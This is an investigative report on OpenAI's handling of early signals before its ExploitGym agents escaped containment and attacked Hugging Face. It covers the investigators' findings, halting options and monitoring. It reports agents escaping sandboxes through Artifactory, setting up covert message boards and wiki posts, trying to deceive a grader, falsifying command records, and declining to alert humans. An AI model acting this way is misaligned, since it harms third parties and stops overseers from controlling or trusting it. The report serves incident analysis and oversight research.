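Perhaps nobody deliberately decided to continue or restart testing. "Resumed" implies that the evaluations had stopped, but OpenAI does not say that anyone ordered a pause. Agents needed Artifactory to install software, so their runs may have failed when it went down and started again when it came back. If so, OpenAI never weighed the misbehavior against the value of the tests. That would be a poor defense, but it would not amount to deciding to accept a known danger. OpenAI now plans to specify who can approve restarting a run after such an incident, which suggests the responsibility was unclear in July.

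The case for restarting is that OpenAI had found a flaw, closed it and told the manufacturer. Agents then escaped through a different flaw, which OpenAI could not have patched because it did not know about it. Companies routinely recover from break-ins like this, and they don't usually keep a repaired service offline until they can prove it has no other flaws.

Security critics reply that OpenAI fixed too little. flyingpenguin's *Black Hat OpenAI Presentation Digs a Deeper Hole* calls the rebuild "eradication without root cause removal", because agents could still write to Artifactory afterwards. The agents' second message board supports this criticism. They created folders and put messages in the folder names, using requests that required no login, so removing the shared credential didn't stop them.

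In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), security engineer Marius Horatau traces the root cause further back, to the design of the test environment. He points out that OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but let all of them reach a shared component with network access. Browser makers, he notes, assume that someone will eventually break out of a sandbox and build further defenses around it. The rebuilt Artifactory had tighter rules but still sat between the agents and the internet.

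OpenAI can be criticized more strongly for restarting the test than for missing a particular flaw. Agents had just found one previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, so it was plausible that they would find another. OpenAI gave them another chance to do so on a test that rewards finding ways into software, again without monitors reading their reasoning.

Rebuilding a server also did not change the models. IM1 had trained while agents were using the first message board, and it may have learned then that improvised communication was useful. In *What Happened*, published before OpenAI's technical report, Zvi Mowshowitz called continuing from that point worse than the company's other failures, including those behind the Hugging Face attack. But he was mainly criticizing the continued training, and he assumed that OpenAI had known what the agents were doing on the board. OpenAI did not stop all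 training of IM1 until July 25.

### How the leaders could have missed the message board

OpenAI's main explanation is that, on July 5 and 6, the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response." The technical report that gives this explanation also describes responders tracing the June 27 scanning to an evaluation that was using the board.

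Both statements can be true, since on-call staff may know things their leaders do not. What went wrong depends on how much the staff understood and what they did with that knowledge.

Perhaps only the on-call team knew. Its members may have seen that agents were exchanging notes, thought it unimportant, and closed the case without telling anyone senior. Eight days later, the people investigating the takeover may not have found the record of the earlier alert, or may not have read it. If so, the team failed to escalate the alert in June, and the July investigation was thin, since checking for recent alerts about a compromised service is a basic step. The investigators also had the message board, because they had preserved Artifactory's storage. Mowshowitz puts the number of messages on it in the hundreds of thousands.

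The on-call staff may instead have understood less than the report implies. OpenAI's sentence does not make clear whether they recognized a message board on June 27 or whether OpenAI supplied that description in its August report. They might have seen a test storing odd files in a package service. If so, they had no discovery to pass on, and the problem was that they did not recognize a new kind of misbehavior. OpenAI gives this some support by writing that agents' behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. But the staff had also traced the port scanning, which does fit a long-established category.

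A third possibility is that word of the notes reached the leaders, in a ticket or a summary, but they did not grasp what it meant. The phrase "not apparent" is consistent with this because it is looser than "not reported". In that case, the escalation process would have formally worked, and the failure would lie with the leaders, who were best placed to keep the evaluations off.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, gave a firmer denial on X in August, before the technical report came out: "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". If "we" meant the leaders of the July response, this fits OpenAI's later account and is evidence against the idea that they had heard about the notes but failed to see their significance. If Stuckey meant the whole company, the technical report contradicts him.

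Press accounts of the Black Hat talk had already differed on what OpenAI knew about the agents' messages. On August 6, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI "discovered its models' messages and shut down the operation in early July". Cybersecurity Dive wrote that the agents had exchanged information for months "unbeknownst to OpenAI employees". OpenAI's documents of August 26 contradict both accounts. Some employees had seen message-board activity before July, and the blog post describes clearing the board as a "side effect" of the rebuild.

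On this evidence, knowledge of the problem most likely stayed with the on-call staff. In its blog post, OpenAI blames weak escalation as well as weak responses, which suggests that someone had something to escalate.

Still, the leaders had reason to keep the evaluations off even without knowing about the message board. By July 6 their own investigation had shown that someone had taken administrator control of a service with internet access, using a flaw unknown to its maker, and they were changing what agents could do there. They would have learned from the board how agents were spreading the technique and that fixing one flaw was unlikely to be enough. Not knowing about the board helps explain their confidence in the repair, but not why they apparently asked for so little proof that it had worked.

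### "Could have" and "should have"

On August 26, OpenAI said in one statement that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response and in another that they "should have." The milder "could have" appears in the introduction to the technical report, next to a notice that OpenAI is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing. The report otherwise focuses on technical lessons, which helps explain why it includes the timing of an agent's actions to the minute but no reasons for the June 27 advice.

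The blog post's "should have" appears in a passage on incident response, in the same sentence as the late-May sighting. Both versions begin "with the benefit of hindsight". That phrase weakens even the blog post's admission, because it leaves open whether staff had enough reason to act at the time.

News coverage quoted both wordings. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes "could have". IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes "should have" and attributes it to "the report", although the words come from the blog post. When a reporter asked why employees who knew about the board had apparently not told Stuckey and other executives, an OpenAI spokesperson used the milder wording.

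The June 27 alert is the best candidate for a warning that should have led OpenAI to change something. A working security tool raised it, responders investigated it, and the source was a hacking evaluation that was still running. The late-May team, by comparison, may have seen only a few odd incidents during other work. In June, the company received an alert and did not act on it, so Forlini's statement that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation fairly describes the days of the breach but not the earlier episode.

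### How far hindsight excuses the decisions

After reading OpenAI's technical report, Mowshowitz accepts that the people who restarted the tests did not know about the board, but his verdict is unchanged. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he calls the failure to tell them the most alarming failure of all, "a complete and utter failure of security and security culture".

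He also asks why nobody wondered how so many separate agents knew the same exploit. Copies of one model may find the same exploit independently, but when many of them use it at once, an investigator should at least check whether they are communicating. OpenAI had preserved the storage that contained the answer.

Mowshowitz's claim that teams twice noticed the board and ignored it goes beyond the evidence, because the late-May team's response is unknown. The June responders investigated and then advised against stopping the run, so the claim fits them better, but they may not have understood that the notes connected hundreds of agents.

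Jake Williams, a vice president at the security firm Hunter Strategy, asked why OpenAI had not started watching the tests much sooner if it had picked up signs of an attack on Artifactory. OpenAI could have run the evaluations with its monitors on, rather than stopping them or carrying on as before. It had ten days between the June 27 alert and the restart to arrange this. OpenAI has not explained why it did not, although it says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

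Stuckey's defense is that the "investigative thesis" in early July was "wildly different from what we know now." He also wrote that there is "always room for improvement" and that the problem is obvious in hindsight. He did not say what the thesis was. Investigators may have believed that agents had overloaded a package server and abused one faulty login route. If so, rebuilding the server and blocking the route was a sensible response.

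Nobody reading an odd note in Artifactory in June could have predicted that hundreds of agents would attack Hugging Face to find clues about a grader, so OpenAI has a good defense against the charge that it should have foreseen the attack. That defense is much weaker for the restart, because OpenAI already knew about the scanning and the takeover, and its staff had recognized both as security problems.

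### Pressure to keep testing

A New York Times investigation from late September gives a possible reason why continuing was the default. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the version republished by The Straits Times, reports that two employees warned top executives months before the agents went rogue. The executives answered that tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time.

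In a Chinese-language summary of the investigation for the news site DoNews, Yang (2026) reports that the emails included complaints about inadequate monitoring of OpenAI's newest models during tests, and that the two employees say the company added no further controls. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

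The emails concern monitoring, the safeguard that was missing in July. If the account is right, executives had heard that their tests lacked monitoring and had prioritized speed, which makes it harder to treat the unmonitored restart as a simple oversight.

The employees wrote months earlier, so what they wrote is not evidence of what anyone thought on June 27 or July 7. Nothing published so far shows that the on-call staff or the leaders of the July response had a release date in mind. OpenAI never intended to release IM1, so a deadline could have mattered more for its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Deadline pressure can also influence decisions without anyone mentioning it. On-call staff who know their executives want tests finished quickly have a reason to let a doubtful run continue, and engineers have a reason to restore a broken service within hours.

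## What did outside researchers find, and what could they not check?

Most of the public evidence about the breach comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators into the company, where they read the agents' messages and reasoning from the days of the attack. Other researchers, who had no access to OpenAI, searched public websites and found that its agents had been using a German wiki as a message board since May. Both groups learned a lot about the agents but very little about what OpenAI's staff knew.

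### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of the company's models for the analysis.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit at the end of July, then invited the investigators back twice in August, largely because of gaps in their data. OpenAI had selected the first transcripts they received, about 285, by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see what was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI ran a larger version of the test and concluded that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity.

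OpenAI then handed over nearly 1,200 transcripts, one for every ExploitGym agent that a simple text search linked to the main board. When the investigators repeated their test, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more. METR estimates that it ended up with records of a little over 90% of what agents did on the board from July 7 to 13.

The three investigators had far more material than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the board held 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. It made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it described an agent's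 attempt to put malicious code into a private Hugging Face repository without making clear that the code was malicious. METR cannot rule out that the model lied in some of its analysis.

METR counted the agents on the board mainly through a text search. Its count of agents that joined the attack depends more on a model's judgment, because GPT-5.6 Sol classified the transcripts.

### Which dates the investigation covered

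Published accounts differ on the period covered. The web version of METR's report gives it as June 26 to July 13. According to a thread summarizing the findings, which Greenblatt reposted for METR and Redwood on August 27, OpenAI defined the period as July 7 to 13. Nolan describes it as roughly the week of the breach.

According to a footnote in the full report, OpenAI set the investigation's dates as June 26 to July 13, but nearly every transcript the investigators read was from July 7 or later. They therefore had almost no evidence about the first takeover of Artifactory, the June 27 alert or the July 5 discovery, although all three fell within those dates.

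OpenAI told the investigators it had chosen June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day. Checking this was outside the investigators' scope.

### What the July records show

According to METR, roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents were a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched on ExploitGym. About 700 of the 1,200 went on to attack Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

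According to Greenblatt's thread, agents found their general method of computing flags within four hours. They wrongly expected a grader to check their work and spent the next days trying to deceive it. Some built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack and tried to swap them in. Others tried to tamper with the grading itself or with the records of their own actions. Agents also ended their own runs early so that others could learn how the grader worked.

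The tampering with records partly worked. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents made the record show a false result for a command. The cases METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it could have missed subtler ones. Agents had learned to falsify parts of the technical records that Hawley has demanded, which is a reason for some caution about those records.

The agents did not falsify their written reasoning, however. METR found that they often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but showed only rare and weak signs of wanting to evade humans. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. Anyone reading that reasoning on July 11 could easily have seen what was happening, but OpenAI had left its monitors off.

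OpenAI also could not rely on the agents to report one another. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another noted that there was no user to notify. Some raised their concerns with the other agents on the message board instead.

### June 26 to July 6

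The investigators saw one transcript from the days before OpenAI restarted its tests. OpenAI gave it to them at their request, and it came from the agent believed to have been the first to gain administrator access to Artifactory.

In METR's paraphrase, the agent noticed that agents working on different tasks had made a bulletin board and were trying to help one another. It also discussed instructions that another agent had posted, and described that agent as coordinating. On June 26, the records already showed an agent taking over an internal company service and finding other agents cooperating there, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart.

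Anyone who read that transcript at the time should have seen the danger. Nothing in METR's account of it points to Hugging Face, but the account shows that the isolation had failed in two ways, which a reader could have understood without special knowledge of AI.

Finding the transcript would have been harder. The investigators needed an AI model to get through the July records, even though they knew what they were looking for. The June 27 alert did lead OpenAI's on-call staff to an ExploitGym run, but OpenAI does not say in its account of the alert whether they opened any transcripts.

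The on-call staff's claim to have missed the point is more believable if they saw only file names in Artifactory than if they read an agent's reasoning. The first message on the July board read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", a request for help with a flaw that seemed impossible to exploit. METR's investigators found such messages hard to interpret without the surrounding transcripts. But the notes from May that OpenAI has published are in plainer English, and METR did not see the ones from June.

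METR saw no message-board activity between June 26 and July 6. OpenAI assured the investigators that they were not missing any critical steps related to the incident in that period, but they could not verify this. OpenAI's own chronology includes the June 27 alert and the agents' lasting control of Artifactory from June 29. Both events are among the most important for judging whether OpenAI should have restarted its tests, though perhaps neither was critical to the attack on Hugging Face, since agents later escaped through a different flaw.

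### What the investigators could not ask

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to study: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym encouraged the misbehavior. OpenAI asked for the last question.

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about the agents' behavior and how the company had put the data together. None of the investigation's questions was about people, and its scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation, and the incidents in training. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and had no mandate to check it.

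Their work can therefore test only part of Hawley's charge. It cannot show who detected the misbehavior before the breach or what they thought of it, so it cannot show whether anyone was reckless. The closest evidence is in a footnote, which says several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. But the investigators spoke to them only after the breach, while OpenAI was investigating it, so the OpenAI researchers may have learned of this behavior long after it happened.

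The report is more useful on whether OpenAI kept testing. OpenAI told METR that it had paused some evaluations while it dealt with the takeover of Artifactory, and METR writes that on July 7 the company "gave approval to restart experiments". Someone therefore approved the restart, and it is unlikely that the tests resumed automatically once Artifactory was working. METR does not say who approved it or what that person knew.

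METR also reports that when OpenAI restarted the tests, it launched several big experiments, gave the agents varying budgets, and let many of them run for days. Whoever approved this was allowing far more than a short trial of the repaired system. The earliest run in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, roughly three hours before agents reached the internet again.

### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

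Critics objected that OpenAI had set the terms of an investigation into itself. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. According to Nolan, Wildeford compared the task to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage and having only days to read thousands of pages of logs.

The comparison is fair about the time available but too harsh about the July evidence, most of which the investigators eventually received. It is fairer for June, because they did not receive the messages from the first board, even though OpenAI had preserved the storage that held them.

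David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that groups such as METR can enter a company only if the company lets them, so they have to stay on good terms with it. METR partly concedes this. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they write that this affected their judgment calls about drafting, editing and redactions. They still stand by their conclusions.

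OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It let the investigators quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, out of more than 100 in the private version, so they paraphrased others. Its feedback also led to corrections and to changes in emphasis and tone. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions "except where explicitly noted". One noted cut covers how OpenAI trained and used IM1, which would help outsiders judge whether the company should have stopped using the model earlier.

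The redactions seem a smaller problem than the choice of questions, because METR says where most of the important cuts are, but no reader can tell what METR would have found in the records it never received. In late July, The Decoder reports, METR called for investigations into what drives agents' misbehavior and how training and deployment produce it. The OpenAI investigation was narrower, leaving out how the behavior arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

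Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to examine a broader pattern of agent activity, but that others, including legal advisers, resisted (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, September 4). An OpenAI spokesperson called claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation "false" and said the company had acted in good faith by working with outside experts.

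OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* makes a modest and accurate claim for METR's work, calling it a third-party assessment of "the model behavior observed during the incident". OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

### Agents on a German wiki

The Reuters story was mainly about DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher and former quantitative trader, found agents' messages there in late August while searching the web for unauthorized agent activity.

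By then the messages were months old. In Willison's timeline, agents began posting collections of links on May 24. A human moderator noticed them on June 2 and removed them as spam. Activity rose sharply on June 16, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. When the moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". The posts stopped on June 22, apart from a last burst on July 1 and 2.

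Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages, posted under 3,700 names the agents had given themselves. Before that, the wiki had received about 20 edits in a decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Agents shared answers, ways around their restrictions, and ideas for attacking the wiki. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, considers the agents' efforts to tamper with the site attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputes that description.

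The researchers had several reasons for attributing the posts to OpenAI, none of them conclusive alone. About half the agents used names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose a name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. OpenAI employees had also visited the site repeatedly. OpenAI removed most of the doubt after the story appeared, when it described the "wiki incident" as similar to other cases of misalignment it had disclosed, in which a model fails to follow human intentions.

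The agents were probably not taking a hacking test, although Ars Technica thought they likely were. The backup page named in one agent's warning was about construction wages, and the researchers believe OpenAI had given the agents difficult research questions and allowed them to read the web but not to post. If the researchers are right, the agents did not need to break out of a sandbox to get online. Staff who saw the posts would then have learned that OpenAI's agents were getting around their restrictions and cooperating by the thousand, but not that its sandboxes leaked.

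### When OpenAI knew about the wiki

Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks before the September 4 story and kept quiet about it while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. If so, the company probably knew about the wiki when it published its technical report on August 26. Its spokesperson said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and did not belong in a report on that incident.

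Hawley's charge depends on whether anyone at OpenAI knew before the restart on July 7. The best evidence that someone did is the visits from OpenAI on June 21, one day before the posts stopped. Visits after the posts stopped would be much weaker evidence, because staff could have made them during a later review. The posts may also have stopped on June 22 because the agents' runs finished, with no connection to the visits. If OpenAI did intervene, the burst of edits in July suggests that it had not stopped every agent from posting.

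The wiki alone therefore does not prove that OpenAI knew in June. If someone there did know, the case for the restart is weaker, because the company would have seen large-scale unauthorized cooperation about two weeks beforehand. But that person might not have worked with the team running ExploitGym.

A report that OpenAI sent to the European Commission might narrow down the date. As Nolan explains, EU law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. The commission confirmed receiving a report about the wiki but would not say when.

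### More than ten other sites

After the wiki story came out, others knew what to search for, and volunteers began finding new sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed the work of six individuals and groups on September 9. Andrew Yoon of the California nonprofit CivAI counted 18 further sites that agents had used between May and July, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify every site, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed there were more than ten.

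Most of the sites were obscure. They included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, and link shorteners run by Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. Investigators recognized the agents by strings of text or usernames that also appeared on the German wiki, or by attempts to answer the same unusual questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Some also traced activity to Azure.

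These methods show that the posts probably came from the same set of agents, but their link to OpenAI is less direct than the German wiki's. Fortune (2026) calls the agents "seemingly built by OpenAI". Reuters describes the agents' behavior as closer to spam than to hacking, and it was much milder than the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI did not tell Reuters how many sites its agents had used or why it had kept the activity quiet. It said that a broader review was under way and had not yet found anything "matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That does not rule out many less serious incidents, including some that could have served as warnings. Von Arx, whose group had the longest list, said that all the counts were incomplete and that "we have no idea how much is out there."

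## What would a halt have required, and would it have prevented the breach?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from ExploitGym runs that OpenAI launched from July 7 onward, so refusing to restart the test that day would almost certainly have prevented the July 11 breach. But it might only have postponed an attack if OpenAI had later resumed the same test in the same environment. An earlier halt would have left more time for repairs, but the staff who could have called for one knew less about what needed repairing.

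### Four things OpenAI could have stopped

The smallest halt would have been to end one run, which requires responders to know which run is misbehaving and have a way to shut it down. On June 27 they had traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation, and they presumably had a way to stop it, since they advised that doing so was "not required". OpenAI would have lost the unfinished tasks and the computing time already spent on them. But other runs would have continued, as they did on July 12 after a large share of the attacking agents had stopped.

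Suspending ExploitGym would have meant ending every active run and blocking new ones. Someone would have had to recognize that the problem was in the test or its environment rather than in a single unusual run. OpenAI would also have known less about how well its models can hack, which matters most for a model it is about to release. But on August 7, eighteen days after blocking the test, OpenAI was still able to determine that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), though some of the evidence may have predated the block.

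To stop all use of IM1, staff would have had to find every job running any saved version of the model. The commercial cost would have been small, because only a few employees used IM1 and OpenAI never meant to sell it.

OpenAI had already halted a whole model in this way. It described the case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, the day its responders connected ExploitGym with Hugging Face. Staff had told a model built for very long tasks to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. After incidents like this one, OpenAI paused internal access to the model, built a monitor that could interrupt its sessions, and restored limited access several weeks before July 20. So before the breach, OpenAI knew how to stop people using a model and had treated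 sandbox escapes as reason enough to do so.

Stopping IM1's training would have kept OpenAI from rewarding more bad habits, but it would not have affected agents already running on a saved version. It would also have been the most expensive halt. OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because of the breach and partly because of Astra. It reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its security work in this period but gives no figure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, says the pause was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. She also cites experts' estimates that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the hack cost $4 million to $15 million, which does not include the lost training time.

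OpenAI has not said who could have ordered any of these halts in June or July. Under the safety incident plan in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, response teams investigate incidents and "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain" them. OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and a port scan by an AI agent could plausibly fall under either. OpenAI's policy also did not clearly oblige anyone to act. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during a model's development only once the model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, and OpenAI has not said that IM1 reached it.

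### How the shutdown went in late July

OpenAI carried out all four kinds of halt after the alert of July 19. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (UTC) | What OpenAI stopped | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| July 19, 17:37 | Began ending active ExploitGym runs | 5½ hours |
| July 20 | Blocked all new ExploitGym runs and cut research sandboxes off from Artifactory | About 1 day |
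| By July 23 | Staff reported all jobs using IM1's model family shut down; OpenAI locked the models' files | 4 days |
| July 25 | All training and use of IM1 and of models derived from it | 6 days |
| July 29 | One more saved version from the same family, which the earlier sweep had missed | 10 days |

OpenAI could therefore start ending runs within hours and suspend the whole evaluation within a day, using the tools it had in July. Stopping a model took much longer. The July 23 reports were premature, since a version was still running on July 29. The July 25 order suggests that other work on IM1 had also continued.

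A halt in June would probably have gone more slowly than the response in July. By July 20 OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into another company, and it mobilized teams across the business, along with outside lawyers and security consultants. It also briefly paused all research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, which was a broader step than any of the four halts. An on-call team investigating a port scan could not have ordered that pause.

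Even on July 19, the delay in shutting agents down let them do more damage. Between the alert at 12:03 and the first shutdowns, they read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems and took full control of an underlying server. Part of the delay was probably unavoidable, because responders first had to trace the alert to ExploitGym. In late August, OpenAI was still developing company-wide tools to find and halt evaluations by type of job, agent or task, and still working out who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

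### Late May: about 46 days before the breach

The team that saw the message board in late May could have asked for the work it was observing to stop. Suspending ExploitGym would not have addressed what the team saw, because the May incidents OpenAI describes arose in training and other research. IM1 may not have existed yet. OpenAI says only that it began training several research models over May and June, while Mowshowitz says training of "the model", apparently IM1, began on June 11.

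A few days' pause would have achieved little by itself, because agents would have found the old notes still in Artifactory when they resumed. OpenAI would have had to use the pause to stop agents writing there and to close their route to the internet. It had 46 days, which was enough time for both. In July it took about a day to cut its sandboxes off from Artifactory. Proper replacements took longer, and on August 18, 29 days after the cutoff, OpenAI still had a significant number of jobs waiting to move to safer environments.

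The repair could also have changed IM1, which OpenAI trained while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI found that training reinforced improvised communication, and that this "likely made the idea to use Artifactory" as a message board more obvious to agents during the tests. If OpenAI had closed Artifactory in May, IM1 would have had fewer chances to learn to communicate this way.

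But agents could invent a message board without having seen one. The agent that left the first note on May 12 had no board to learn from, and OpenAI thinks the behavior grew out of training that legitimately rewarded agents for working together. According to METR, each agent in July could see in Artifactory which packages others had been fetching, so a stuck agent could discover that other agents were there before anyone left a message. Measuring how much the board contributed would require a comparison with a similar model trained without it, which OpenAI has not published.

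A halt in late May would probably have prevented this attack if OpenAI had used it to close Artifactory to agents, but probably not if OpenAI had only stopped one training run. OpenAI's staff also had less reason to order this halt than any other, given what they are known to have seen. Mowshowitz objects that agents messaging each other or getting online is "not the kind of thing you can shrug off". Both behaviors were good reasons to investigate, and the internet access was a good reason to stop the run, but they did not justify stopping training across the company.

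### June 27: 14 days before the breach

Ending the one run that staff had traced on June 27 would probably not have prevented the breach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started later, after OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory, and got out through a different flaw.

A halt would have helped if it had led to a search of Artifactory. Responders could then have found the agents' two administrator accounts within about a day of their creation, and removed the plug-in before agents first ran it on June 29. They could also have read the message board while the agents were still writing on it.

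But finding the takeover in June might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI found it on July 5, repaired Artifactory, and was testing again two days later. It could easily have done the same at the end of June, and the attack might then have come earlier. On June 27, though, the responders had already connected Artifactory with an ExploitGym run and, according to OpenAI's later description, with a message board. If the leaders had heard about the board along with the takeover, patching one flaw would have looked much less adequate.

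Suspending ExploitGym on June 27 would therefore have had a reasonable chance of preventing the breach, but only because of what people could have learned during the suspension.

### July 7: four days before the breach

On July 7, a halt would have required OpenAI only to leave the evaluations off, since they were already off. It would not have had to track down any running agents or redesign its research network, for which four days would have been very little time.

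Keeping IM1 out of the restarted test might have prevented the breach. IM1 powered nearly all the agents involved, and the one GPT-5.6 Sol agent that ran code on a Hugging Face server did so by reproducing a technique that IM1 agents had already used. GPT-5.6 Sol agents might eventually have found a way out on their own, but with far fewer agents looking, they would probably have taken longer. Stopping IM1's training on July 7 would not have affected the breach, because the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had already trained.

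OpenAI could also have limited the damage after restarting by running a small trial with one batch of agents. METR found that the company launched further batches on July 10 and 11, and many of those agents joined the board. A small trial would have given agents less help and staff less material to read, although nobody seems to have been reading it.

Waiting would not have removed the causes of the attack. The second flaw in Artifactory would still have been unknown, and IM1 would still have been stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. If OpenAI had resumed on July 14 with the same setup, agents would very likely have escaped again, though they might not have ended up at Hugging Face. Waiting would have prevented an attack only if OpenAI had changed one of these conditions before resuming.

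### Why test without safeguards, and would isolation have been enough?

Testing with safeguards on would hide what a model could do for someone who got past them, and OpenAI might then build defenses that are too weak. Even with safeguards off, a test can underestimate a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single measurement of those abilities as a minimum, because people may later find better ways to use the model. OpenAI gave some ExploitGym agents far more reasoning time than its customers get for the same reason.

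The argument is weaker for IM1 than for GPT-5.6 Sol, because customers were never going to use IM1. OpenAI still had reason to measure IM1's hacking ability, since a model that is good at hacking is a danger to the company network it runs on. But that danger is also a reason to isolate the model better before the test begins.

The agents' progress in July is evidence that isolation could have worked. On July 9, according to OpenAI's technical report, two IM1 agents separately took full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls stopped it. It got out only by exploiting Artifactory, the opening OpenAI had left for software packages.

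OpenAI could have closed that opening for ExploitGym by installing the necessary packages in advance, or by giving each run its own copy of them on a server with no outside connection. Some tasks might have failed because a package was missing. On July 6, Artifactory had just been rebuilt and the evaluations were still off. Leaving ExploitGym disconnected at that point would have been much less disruptive than a long halt and would probably have stopped this attack.

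A halt might not have stopped every attack. On July 19, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of Artifactory's container onto the server beneath it, so an agent with enough time may find a flaw in whatever contains it. OpenAI now says it puts two independent layers of network controls around its riskiest jobs, so that one failure does not let an agent out. Some of those jobs may still use a shared service that provides stored copies of web content. This exception deserves particular scrutiny because agents got around the restrictions of a similar service, WebCache, in May.

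Isolating agents can replace halting them only if they haven't already gotten out. Once they have stored passwords and messages elsewhere, someone has to stop them and clean up. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to Artifactory with a key and code that earlier agents had left behind.

### Would OpenAI's present monitors have caught the agents?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the breach. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which read the agent's reasoning and actions as a whole. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

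The claim is plausible because the monitors would have had plenty to find. Agents reached the internet at 00:06 on July 8 and first extracted settings from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on July 11. A monitor would have had more than 52 hours to detect a single serious violation and still page someone a day before that extraction. By then agents had set up a message board and taken over another company's customer application, and they were writing openly about it in their reasoning.

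The claim is also surprisingly modest, because a monitor that recognized the first escape to the internet would have given more than three days' warning. OpenAI does not say which "initial relevant activity" its improved monitor would have caught, so either the company is being cautious or the monitor would have missed the escape.

The bigger problem is that OpenAI had already used this incident to improve its monitors when it reported that they were "very effective" at flagging it. A better test would use incidents that played no part in improving the monitors. OpenAI has not published the share of violations the monitors caught or the number of false alarms.

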